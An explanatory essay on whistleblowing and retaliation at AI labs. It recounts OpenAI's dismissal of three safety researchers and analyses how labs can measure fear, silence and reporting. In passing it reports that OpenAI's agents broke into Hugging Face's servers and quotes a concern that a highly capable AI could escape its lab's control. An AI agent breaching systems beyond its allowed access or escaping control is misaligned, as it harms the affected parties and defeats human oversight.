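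By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. Balesni says he circulated it inside the company and raised it with a senior executive and a board member. He also gave a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's servers in July. He says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the logs.

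On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI fired all three.

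Korbak and Balesni give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He told the Journal that OpenAI had described a breach of trust involving a third party and "unsanctioned channels". Balesni wrote on X that he was told in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ reported that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both men say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

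Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, she says the company had given her the access for recruiting and IT didn't act on her request to remove it. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that their contacts with outsiders were coordinated with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to embed outside safety assessors, keep its most advanced models monitorable and protect open discussion between its researchers and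 outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups, because they believed the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Separately, Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI fired him because of his warnings about monitoring. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

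OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It agreed with the letter on monitorability and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It would not argue over the details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

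OpenAI has largely conceded that the three raised concerns and that its leaders knew, since it thanked them for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". It hasn't said who made the decision. The two accounts differ on whether the concerns led to it.

Several things count in the researchers' favour. OpenAI has not said publicly what any of them shared, and the researchers say it never told them in writing either, which makes the accusation almost impossible to answer. OpenAI's explanation also seems to have changed. Wang heard that the problem was her access to an inbox, but the company later said the access was not a problem. Courts often treat a changing explanation as a sign that the original one was a pretext. But an employer withholding details for legal or privacy reasons can sound much the same, and thezvi, who leans towards the researchers, accepts that OpenAI could have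 good reasons it cannot easily share.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. The inquiry followed a specific news story about a closely guarded subject, and OpenAI isn't the only lab that guards it. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access that October, it barred staff from sharing model architectures, the internal designs of its models. Self-deleting messages also prevent an employer from checking what its staff sent, though Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

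The choice of these three people proves little about whether OpenAI retaliated. Staff who worked hardest on monitorability were also the most likely to be in touch with Greenblatt, so an honest leak inquiry and a pretextual one could easily have led to the same people. It would be more useful to compare the three with the others whom security called in. If one of those others had the same contacts and Signal settings but had never criticised the company, and kept their job, OpenAI's defence would look weak. It would look much stronger if OpenAI had previously fired people for similar breaches who had no history of raising concerns.

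If OpenAI fired Korbak only for how he communicated with METR, and he had broken no rule, the dismissal was unfair, but it was retaliation only if the company objected partly to his raising a concern. An investigator would therefore need the inquiry's findings, the policies in force at the time, and whatever Korbak's managers had told him he could discuss with METR.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The deadline was 13 November, and no answer appears to be public. Three days after the deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. These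 agreements partly meet the letter's first request, though thezvi argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September, and they don't address why the company fired the three.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

Two disputes at one company cannot show how often reporting leads to punishment, and neither can a longer list of well-known cases. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 facts about each case. Where the evidence was unclear, they give a range whose low end excludes the unclear cases and whose high end includes them.

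Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%, had little or no effect on 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. It helped Erin Brockovich, for example, who exposed the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

Beri and Baker point out that their sample is small, leans towards famous cases and includes only people whose disclosures succeeded. Another problem for studying internal reporting is that such a sample would hardly ever include people whose manager listened and fixed the problem. Half of the 30 people in it first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% ended up going outside it.

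Notable cases can greatly overstate the rate of retaliation, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report problems and 100 of them suffer retaliation, a true rate of 10%. Suppose also that 15% of the cases with retaliation become well known, through a lawsuit or a newspaper story, but only 1% of the others do. The list of notable cases would then contain 15 people who suffered retaliation and 9 who didn't, a rate of 62.5%. These numbers are invented, but the result falls inside Beri and Baker's range, so their figures are compatible with retaliation being either common or fairly rare among everyone who reports.

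### Following everyone who reports

A lab can get a better estimate by following all of its reporters, including those whose cases are not well known. For each person who made a logged report, an analyst picks several colleagues who did not report but were working at the lab on the day of the report, matched on job, seniority, length of service and most recent rating. The analyst then tracks pay, ratings, promotions and departures in both groups for a year or two. The starting values should come from before the manager first heard of the concern. If the worker argued with the manager in March and filed a report in June, an April rating may already reflect the argument.

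In a hypothetical lab with 40 reporters and 160 matched colleagues, 12 of the reporters (30%) and 24 of the colleagues (15%) leave within a year. If reporters had left at the same rate as their colleagues, 6 would have gone, so there are 6 extra departures to explain.

With groups this small the gap is very uncertain. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 160) ≈ 0.078

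or 7.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0 to 30 points. The data are therefore compatible with almost no difference and with reporters leaving at three times their colleagues' rate. Another common formula gives about 1 to 31, so it would be silly to make much of whether the interval just touches zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the lab would need roughly 85 reporters with four matches each. Most labs would have to combine several years of reports.

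Even a precise gap would not prove retaliation, because people who report may have been more likely to leave in the first place. Suppose the lab had asked everyone before any of the reports whether they were thinking of leaving:

| Answer before the reports | Reporters | Reporters who left | Matched colleagues | Colleagues who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of leaving | 20 | 10 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
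| Not thinking of leaving | 20 | 2 (10%) | 140 | 14 (10%) |
| Total | 40 | 12 (30%) | 160 | 24 (15%) |

The totals are the same as before, but within each row reporters left at the same rate as their colleagues. Reporting made no difference to departures here. The reporters included more people who were already unhappy.

Reporting can also lead to a departure without any punishment. Someone may resign because the lab ignored their concern or because the experience was exhausting. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half described health problems caused by stress. Other researchers leave for better offers, which a reputation for taking safety seriously may help them get.

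A lab may have retaliated even if employees who reported concerns left at the same rate as matched employees who did not. Workers with unvested shares, or a visa that depends on their job, may put up with bad treatment and stay, so the analyst also needs to compare pay, ratings and promotions. If a manager punishes a whole team for one member's report, comparing the reporter only with teammates will understate the harm, so some of the matched employees should come from elsewhere in the company.

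Comparing reporters whose managers know they reported with those who gave their names only to Compliance helps separate retaliation from general unhappiness. Managers can't retaliate against someone for a report unless they know who made it, so retaliation by managers should show up mainly in the first group, while general unhappiness should show up in both. The two groups won't be perfectly alike, since people who expect trouble are more likely to keep their names from their manager.

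Separating dismissals from resignations also helps. Suppose the lab had dismissed 5 of the 12 reporters who left, but only 4 of the 160 colleagues. At the colleagues' rate, it would have dismissed one reporter. A prior wish to leave would not easily explain that difference, and with only five cases, an investigator could take each one through the four steps.

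## Why staff stay silent when no one has been punished

A lab could investigate every complaint of retaliation, correctly find that none had occurred, and still have staff who stay silent out of fear. People decide whether to report based on what they think will happen to them, and some staff at AI labs have so much to lose that even a small risk of retaliation can deter them.

### What a report might cost

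Take a researcher with $5 million in unvested shares, which she loses if she leaves the company too soon. She believes there is a 2% chance that reporting a safety concern would get her dismissed. (The figures in this example and the later ones are invented.) Her expected loss is

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

She has to weigh this against the chance that the report does some good. If she thinks it has a 5% chance of changing the decision, reporting is worthwhile only if she values that change at $2 million or more, since 5% of $2 million is $100,000. She might value it that highly if she thought the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if she had only noticed a sloppy test. Fear on this scale would therefore first stop staff from reporting smaller and less certain concerns, some of which are early signs of a serious problem.

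The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is little more than a guess. At 0.2% the expected loss is $10,000, and at 10% it is $500,000. If another lab would give her $3 million in new shares, she has only $2 million at stake, and at 2% her expected loss falls to $40,000. But expected loss ignores how much worse it is to lose most of one's wealth than a little of it. Economists often account for this by assuming that losing a given fraction of one's wealth is equally bad however rich one is. If the researcher owns $1 million besides the original shares, then on that assumption she would pay about $211,000 to eliminate the 2% risk of losing them, over twice the original expected loss of $100,000. Shares were that large a part of what Daniel Kokotajlo owned when he left OpenAI.

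Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts if it did.

The sum also leaves out losses that aren't financial. Few companies train the most advanced models, and many of their researchers know one another, so a reputation for being difficult can follow someone to the next job. For staff on work visas, losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. In the US, a worker who loses a job while on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Loyalty can also keep staff silent, because reporting that a test was rushed implicates the people who ran it, who may be friends.

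People who joined a lab to make AI safer may worry most about losing influence. A researcher who objects too often might stop getting invited to launch reviews, and would then have no say when something worse came up. So it can seem sensible to stay quiet and save one's credibility for a more serious problem. If everyone on a safety team reasons this way about every problem, the team never objects to anything.

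Some of the omitted factors favour reporting. Many people would be ashamed to have known about a danger and said nothing, and a disaster could make their shares worthless anyway. But the person who reports faces the consequences alone, while everyone benefits. So when five people know about the same flaw, each has a reason to wait for someone else to report it.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

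Lists of famous whistleblowers can overstate how often people suffer for reporting, but a lab's own records can understate it, because the workers who most expect retaliation stay silent and so there is no retaliation to record.

Suppose 100 people at a lab have a safety concern. Eighty work for fair managers and 20 for vindictive ones, and everybody knows which managers are vindictive.

| Manager | Staff with a concern | Risk of retaliation for reporting | Retaliation cases if all reported | Staff who do report | Actual retaliation cases |
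|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80 | 2.5% | 2 | 80 | 2 |
| Vindictive | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 12% | 12 | 80 | 2 |

The lab would find retaliation in 2 of 80 cases, or 2.5%. The other 20 staff face a risk twenty times higher, but the figures don't capture it because fear keeps them from reporting. The lab might therefore wrongly conclude that they were worrying about nothing. If a vindictive manager's whole team is too afraid to report, the manager never has to punish anyone.

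The measured rate can also rise when things improve. If the lab persuades 10 of the 20 to speak up and their managers punish 5 of them, the rate goes from 2.5% to 7.8% (7 of 90). The managers are no worse than before, and the lab has heard 10 more concerns.

Even if everyone faced the same risk and nobody held back a report, a few years without retaliation would be weak evidence that reporting is safe. If the true risk is 2% per report and staff file 30 reports a year, the chance of a year without retaliation is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To rule out a 2% risk with 95% confidence, the lab would need about 150 reports in a row without retaliation, which would take five years. The researcher with the $5 million can therefore know that nobody at her lab has been punished for reporting and still reasonably believe that her own risk is 2%.

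### When fear outruns the facts

Staff can also be far more afraid than their lab's record justifies. They notice when a colleague leaves suddenly, but they seldom hear about a report that went well, because the people involved usually keep it confidential. A lab could handle 29 reports properly and one badly, and the bad one might be the only one staff talk about.

Without an explanation, staff have to guess why someone lost their job. *Employee Silence Is Not Always Consent*, a 2018 article in Rutgers Business Review, describes a senior executive at a financial company who saw colleagues challenge a new boss and then lose their jobs. After that he avoided the boss "at all costs". He seems to have inferred from the timing that they lost their jobs for challenging the boss, and he may have been right.

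How far a single dismissal raises fear depends on how much else people know. Suppose the researcher gives her 2% as much weight as if she had watched ten people report. Then the lab dismisses a colleague who had raised a concern, and she thinks it equally likely that the report was the reason and that it wasn't. Counting this as half a case of retaliation, her new estimate is

(0.02 × 10 + 0.5) / 11 ≈ 6.4%

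Her expected loss rises from $100,000 to about $318,000, even though there may have been no retaliation. If she had based her 2% estimate on a hundred reports, the same dismissal would have raised that estimate only to about 2.5%. A lab can therefore make its staff harder to frighten by telling them about reports that ended well, without naming anyone.

A convincing explanation would also help. If it lowered her suspicion about the dismissal from 50% to 10%, her estimate would be about 2.7% instead of 6.4%. But a company may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little, as OpenAI said it had for the October 2026 dismissals. Its staff will then be more afraid, even if the company acted fairly.

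### Research on silence in ordinary workplaces

Researchers have studied this kind of silence for decades, mostly in businesses outside AI. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common issue was someone's poor performance, though a fifth of the 40 mentioned ethics or fairness.

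Asked why, 12 of the 40 said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", and 11 feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference. Nine mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight didn't want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Many people gave more than one reason, so the counts overlap. Judging by these answers, people seem to worry at least as much about what colleagues will think of them as about formal punishment. The two are connected, because someone whom colleagues consider difficult may find it harder to get help, do worse work as a result, and then miss a promotion.

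Some employees had learned by watching others that speaking up was dangerous. A woman in advertising said she had "seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns". Milliken and colleagues also cite research showing that frightened people more easily remember things that fit their fear, which may lead them to overestimate the danger.

The sample was small and fairly young. All 40 participants were part-time business students at one university who volunteered after hearing what the study was about. People with relevant experiences may have been more likely to volunteer, so the figure of 34 out of 40 is a poor guide to how common silence is elsewhere.

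Surveys of other groups differ widely on how common fear is. UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) reports that Kathleen Ryan and Daniel Oestreich found 70% of 260 people in various industries had hesitated to speak up because they feared repercussions. It also reports that 51% of employees at one Fortune 100 company felt safe speaking up most of the time. Wording may explain part of the gap between 70% and the nine in 40 who mentioned punishment, because "repercussions" can include a bad reputation or a damaged friendship.

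Many people keep quiet without weighing the risk each time. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. In interviews at a large corporation, they found such beliefs behind people's reluctance to make even helpful suggestions. They then surveyed people elsewhere to check for the same beliefs, and in two further studies built questionnaires to measure five of them. The answers helped explain who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known factors.

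*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists the five beliefs. In plain words they are:

- the boss will take criticism of a practice personally;
- nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution;
- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss;
- speaking up is bad for one's career.

The second could be especially harmful at an AI lab, because a researcher who sees a strange test result may feel obliged to explain it before mentioning it, and by then the model may be on sale. The third would discourage people from using even a well-designed direct line to the board.

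Beliefs like these could keep people quiet even under a boss who wants to hear from them. Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship*, an article about the paper, points out that managers often ask for opinions and get only silence. Some of that silence may be a habit staff learned at school or in an earlier job. People also don't always recognise their reluctance as fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that reluctance is sometimes felt "as a sense of inappropriateness". Someone who feels it that way could truthfully say in a survey that they weren't afraid.

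People also may not act as they say they would. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually had. The circumstances seemed to be the best predictor of retaliation, which would be a reason to compare retaliation across teams and managers rather than ask what sort of person gets punished.

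Oelrich (*Intention without action?*, 2021) notes that the 26 samples came from studies with different designs, and that some factors had been measured only for intentions or only for actions. He asked about both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime at their company, and they said what they had done about it. The rest said what they would do in an imagined case.

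Fear was more strongly linked to silence in real cases than in imagined ones. Among people who had faced a real decision, each extra point on a five-point scale of fear went with a drop of 0.32 points in reporting, compared with 0.08 among those imagining one. Real reporters scored 5 and real non-reporters scored 1, so a drop of 0.32 points means people were about 8 percentage points less likely to have reported. People may therefore underestimate how much fear will affect them when they face a real decision. But the gap between real and imagined cases nearly vanished when Oelrich counted only the most definite answers to the imagined case. Those who had kept quiet may also have remembered more fear than they felt, since it gave them a good excuse.

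### Telling fear from futility

One of the three questions in Oelrich's fear scale asked whether people doubted that the company would investigate thoroughly, which is closer to a sense of futility than to fear. The two are easy to confuse because both lead to silence and one person can feel both. For example, a woman at a financial firm, who knew how her boss had answered a colleague's complaint, told Milliken and colleagues that she "wouldn't get anywhere and would only lose out".

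Futility may be a more common reason for silence than fear of punishment. In an article reprinted by BusinessDay, James Detert and two other researchers report that futility was the most common reason for holding back among 439 full-time workers in a US survey, ahead of fear of retribution. Milliken's interviews can't show which is more common, because the numbers of people who cited futility and punishment differed by only one. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers, in which a feeling of powerlessness played a key part in silence. Powerlessness could contribute to both fear and futility, since people without power are easy to punish or ignore.

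The difference matters because the remedies are different. Suppose two workers would each value a changed decision at $3 million, and each has $5 million in unvested shares. The first thinks that if she reports, there is a 10% chance the decision will change and a 10% chance she will lose her job. Her expected gain is $300,000 and her expected loss is $500,000, so she says nothing. If better protection halves the risk she sees, her expected loss falls to $250,000 and she speaks up.

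The second worker sees only a 2% risk but gives the report a 1% chance of success. His expected gain is $30,000 and his expected loss is $100,000. Halving his risk would cut the expected loss to $50,000, which is still more than the gain, so he would stay silent. He would speak up if he believed that reports succeed 10% of the time.

For the first worker, a lab might offer an anonymous channel, check on people after they report, and discipline managers who retaliate. For the second, it would have to answer every report by a deadline, give reasons when it decides against one, and sometimes change a decision. These remedies can conflict, because an anonymous report is harder to follow up, and news that the lab has fixed a particular flaw may reveal who complained about it.

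To choose a remedy, a lab can ask people who kept quiet what they thought would happen if they spoke up. Fear that a manager would hold it against them calls for a different response than a belief that nothing would happen.

### What staff at AI labs have said

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders for its 2025 campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One expected subtle, indirect consequences for using the official channels, rather than dismissal. Another knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Even finding out how to report felt risky to that person, which is a good argument for publishing the policy where anyone can read it unnoticed.

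AIWI also relied on such interviews when it claimed that many AI employees distrust their companies' policies, but it did not say how many people it had interviewed or how it had chosen them. People who agree to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do. AIWI also acknowledged that its conversations gave it a fairly good impression of at least one company's system. It has since drawn up a survey for AI insiders, which it says covers barriers to speaking up, among other topics.

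AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had responded to the campaign by sending the group a cease-and-desist letter. A worker there who learned of the letter might reasonably wonder how the company would treat an employee who complained.

The other main source is the government-commissioned study that Perrigo covered in March 2024, written by staff of the company Gladstone AI. They spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo does not say how many of the experts worked at the labs, so the figure is not a count of worried lab employees. One employee described a lax approach to safety at their lab, and another said their lab had too little in place to stop a highly capable AI from escaping its control.

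Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that many of those who shared such concerns were considering whether to go public, and thought they would probably lose their influence over key decisions if they did. He also called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs were on a safe path, so it probably attracted the most worried researchers. Harris described a fear of going public, but researchers could also lose influence if they annoyed senior colleagues with an internal report. These researchers were willing to tell outsiders privately about the dangers they saw, and it is unclear from the article how many had already told their own managers.

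## Counting reports and reading the trend

To see whether silence among staff is growing, a lab needs a log that counts the same things in the same way every year. Interviews can suggest why staff keep quiet, but they can't show the trend. Vandekerckhove (2026), in *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures*, argues that organisations generally manage their reporting channels badly, even when the people running them mean well. Outsiders can't check whether AI companies do any better, because the major ones publish no outcome data. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists figures they could release, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the share of reporters who later left. It also cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies released statistics on their cases.

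### What goes in the log

The simplest unit to count is one worker raising one concern. If five people complain about the same rushed test, that makes five reports, because the lab wants to know how many people are willing to speak up. If one person tells her manager, then the reporting line, then a director, that is still one report, dated from the first conversation. An email about two unrelated problems counts as two reports.

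Each report also needs an issue number, which the five reports about the rushed test would share. The lab can then count both reports and issues. These counts differ most with petitions. If 200 staff sign a letter about one launch, the log gains 200 reports but only one issue.

Anonymous reports are harder to count, because the handler can't tell whether two similar messages came from one worker or two. The handler can ask through the reporting line. If nobody answers, the handler should log the messages separately and mark them as possible duplicates, so that an analyst can calculate the total with the pair counted as one report or as two.

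The log should cover every route for internal reports, from managers and launch reviews to the board. It should include a reporting line run by an outside firm, because Vandekerckhove's test for whether a channel is internal is where the report ends up. Managers are likely to log reports least reliably, and most will probably fill in no more than a form with a date, a topic and a sentence in the worker's own words. In launch reviews, whoever takes the minutes can give each objection a log number. A chat message should go in only if it counts as an internal report, because copying whole chat channels might stop people from posting.

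Researchers routinely question each other's work, so the log also needs a rule for what to leave out, such as any remark that doesn't meet the definition of a safety concern. Two people should apply the rule separately to the same sample of remarks. If they disagree about a quarter of them, a 20% change in the annual total may only reflect a change in who kept the log.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
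| Dates | When the worker noticed the problem, first raised it, got a reply and saw the case closed |
| Team | The reporter's team and the team responsible for the problem |
| Topic | One entry from a fixed list, such as testing, security or misuse |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be if the reporter is right |
| Identity | Named, named only to Compliance, or anonymous |
| Route | The first person or channel the worker told |
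| Outcome | Whether an investigation found the report correct, and whether the lab changed its decision |
| Wording | The original text, unedited |

Handlers should rate a report's severity when it arrives. If they wait until after the investigation, they will tend to mark mistaken reports as minor, and the log will seem to show that staff who raise serious concerns are nearly always right.

The lab has to keep its definitions fixed because any change to them can look like a change in what staff are doing. If it must change one, it should record the date, keep the old definition in writing and count reports under both definitions for at least a year.

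### Seven measures and their traps

Nearly all the measures a lab can take from its log have both a reassuring and a worrying explanation, whichever way they move.

| Measure | Calculation | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Reports in a year ÷ average staff × 100 | More trust, more problems or fuller logging | More fear or futility, fewer problems or patchier logging |
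| Anonymous share | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | More fear, or a better-known anonymous line | More trust, or less faith in the line's anonymity |
| Substantiation rate | Reports found correct, in whole or part ÷ closed reports | Better investigations, or staff raising only what they can prove | Weaker investigations, or staff raising early suspicions |
| Time to first reply | Median days from report to reply | Neglect or overload | More handlers, or automatic replies |
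| Time to closure | Median days from report to closure | Harder cases, or an old backlog clearing | Faster work, or hasty closures |
| Share through managers | Reports first made to a manager ÷ all reports | More trust in managers, or managers logging more | Staff avoiding managers, or managers logging less |
| Complaints of retaliation | Complaints ÷ people who reported | More retaliation, or more willingness to complain | Less retaliation, or more fear |

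Several measures together are more informative than one. A fall in the reporting rate is stronger evidence of fear if the share of reports made to managers also falls and the anonymous share rises. If replies have slowed and the anonymous share has stayed level, a more likely explanation is that people think reporting is futile.

The share of reports that are anonymous can be misleading because it also depends on how many people give their names. Suppose a lab gets 8 anonymous reports out of 16 one year and 8 out of 10 the next. The share rises from 50% to 80% because named reports fell from 8 to 2, while the number of anonymous reports stayed the same.

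The anonymous share also depends on which reporting routes the log covers. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, found that at the median organisation 71% of web-form reports were anonymous, compared with only 3% of reports made by routes such as email and conversation. If a lab started logging conversations with managers, its anonymous share would therefore fall even if nobody felt safer. Across all routes, NAVEX's median was 55%, and Safecall (2026), another vendor, reports 56% for its own cases.

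A lab's substantiation rate depends on how it counts reports it cannot resolve. Suppose it closes 20 reports and finds 6 correct, 6 mistaken and 8 with too little information to judge (again invented). If it counts all 20, its rate is 30%. NAVEX leaves out unresolved reports, which would make the rate 6 out of 12, or 50%, above NAVEX's median of 44%. A rate close to 100% would be worrying, since it would suggest that staff wait for proof before reporting.

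Many safety concerns don't allow such a finding because they are matters of judgement, such as whether a week is long enough to test a model. The log should therefore also show whether the decision changed.

Time to first reply should run until someone who has read the report answers it, because counting automatic acknowledgements would bring the figure close to zero. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive gives the companies it covers seven days to acknowledge a report, then up to three months to tell the reporter what they are doing about it.

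Average closure times can get worse when a lab is improving. For example, a lab might close six reports in 10 days each and leave four open, so the average for closed cases is 10 days. The next quarter, it closes six new reports just as fast and also closes the four old ones, which have been open for 250 days. The average jumps to 106 days. The median stays at 10 in both quarters, but it doesn't reveal the four neglected cases in either. A better measure is the share of reports received in a given quarter that the lab closed within, say, 90 days. NAVEX's median closure time rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX also warns that a case closed on the day it arrived may only have moved to another department.

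NAVEX also measures the time between an incident and its report, and regards a long gap as a possible sign of fear. The median gap is eight days. At an AI lab, a long gap might just mean that a researcher spent two weeks checking a strange result.

The share of reports that managers log also affects other measures. In NAVEX's data, the median substantiation rate was 60% for reports made by email, conversation and similar routes, and 33% for reports made by telephone hotline. If managers stopped logging what they heard, a lab's substantiation rate could drop even if its investigators worked exactly as before.

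Complaints of retaliation are too rare to show much in a single year. They made up 1.2% of NAVEX's reports in 2025. At that rate, a lab with 16 reports a year would receive about one complaint of retaliation every five years. Investigators substantiated only 16% of the retaliation complaints in NAVEX's data. That could mean most were mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to prove.

### When more reports are good news

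The best-known evidence that a high count can be a good sign comes from hospitals. Amy Edmondson expected nursing units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. Her study, published in 1996 and summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

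The better-led units had more recorded errors. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Adjusting for how ill the patients were made the link slightly stronger. Edmondson concluded that staff in these units were more willing to reveal errors, so their higher rates don't necessarily mean that they made more.

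A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error figures, visited each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the more punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Units differed, sometimes within the same hospital, which is a good reason for a lab to record each reporter's team.

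Edmondson also split the errors by how they were detected. Those known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for those that also appeared in the charts. We would expect this gap if the units differed mainly in willingness to report. But with only eight units, chance could produce a gap of that size, and a survey score for willingness to report had a weaker, statistically nonsignificant correlation with error rates. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors anyone detected.

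Other hospital research often points the opposite way. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better safety attitudes with fewer errors. Several of these relied on nurses' accounts of how often errors happened. A study described in *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* suggests how both patterns could be true. Units with stronger safety practices reported fewer errors, but where those practices were weak, units whose staff trusted the manager reported more. Trust may lead staff to report more of the errors that occur, while good practices reduce how many occur. So if a lab replaced a feared manager with a good one, reports might rise at first and fall later, and both changes would reflect improvement.

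The largest study of companies is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data contained no names or text from the reports. They came from NAVEX, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each firm used its system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with its later legal troubles. Firms with more reports had fewer government fines, fewer material lawsuits and smaller settlements.

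Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes for an earlier draft of their paper, covering over 900 firms, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared firms one standard deviation apart in their use of the internal reporting system, roughly the gap between an average firm and one busier than five in six others. The more active firm had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The effect on lawsuits is small. They found no evidence that active use went with more reports to regulators.

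They argue that internal reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. They also point out that if more reports simply meant more problems, firms with more reports would face more lawsuits, but they faced fewer. But careful managers may both encourage reporting and avoid lawsuits in other ways, which could produce the same pattern even if the reports prevented nothing. The firms that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used theirs less. Statistical adjustments can only account for differences that researchers can measure. Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to AI safety. Someone who reports harassment and gets a fair hearing has less reason to sue, but a researcher worried about a dangerous model would probably never have sued anyway.

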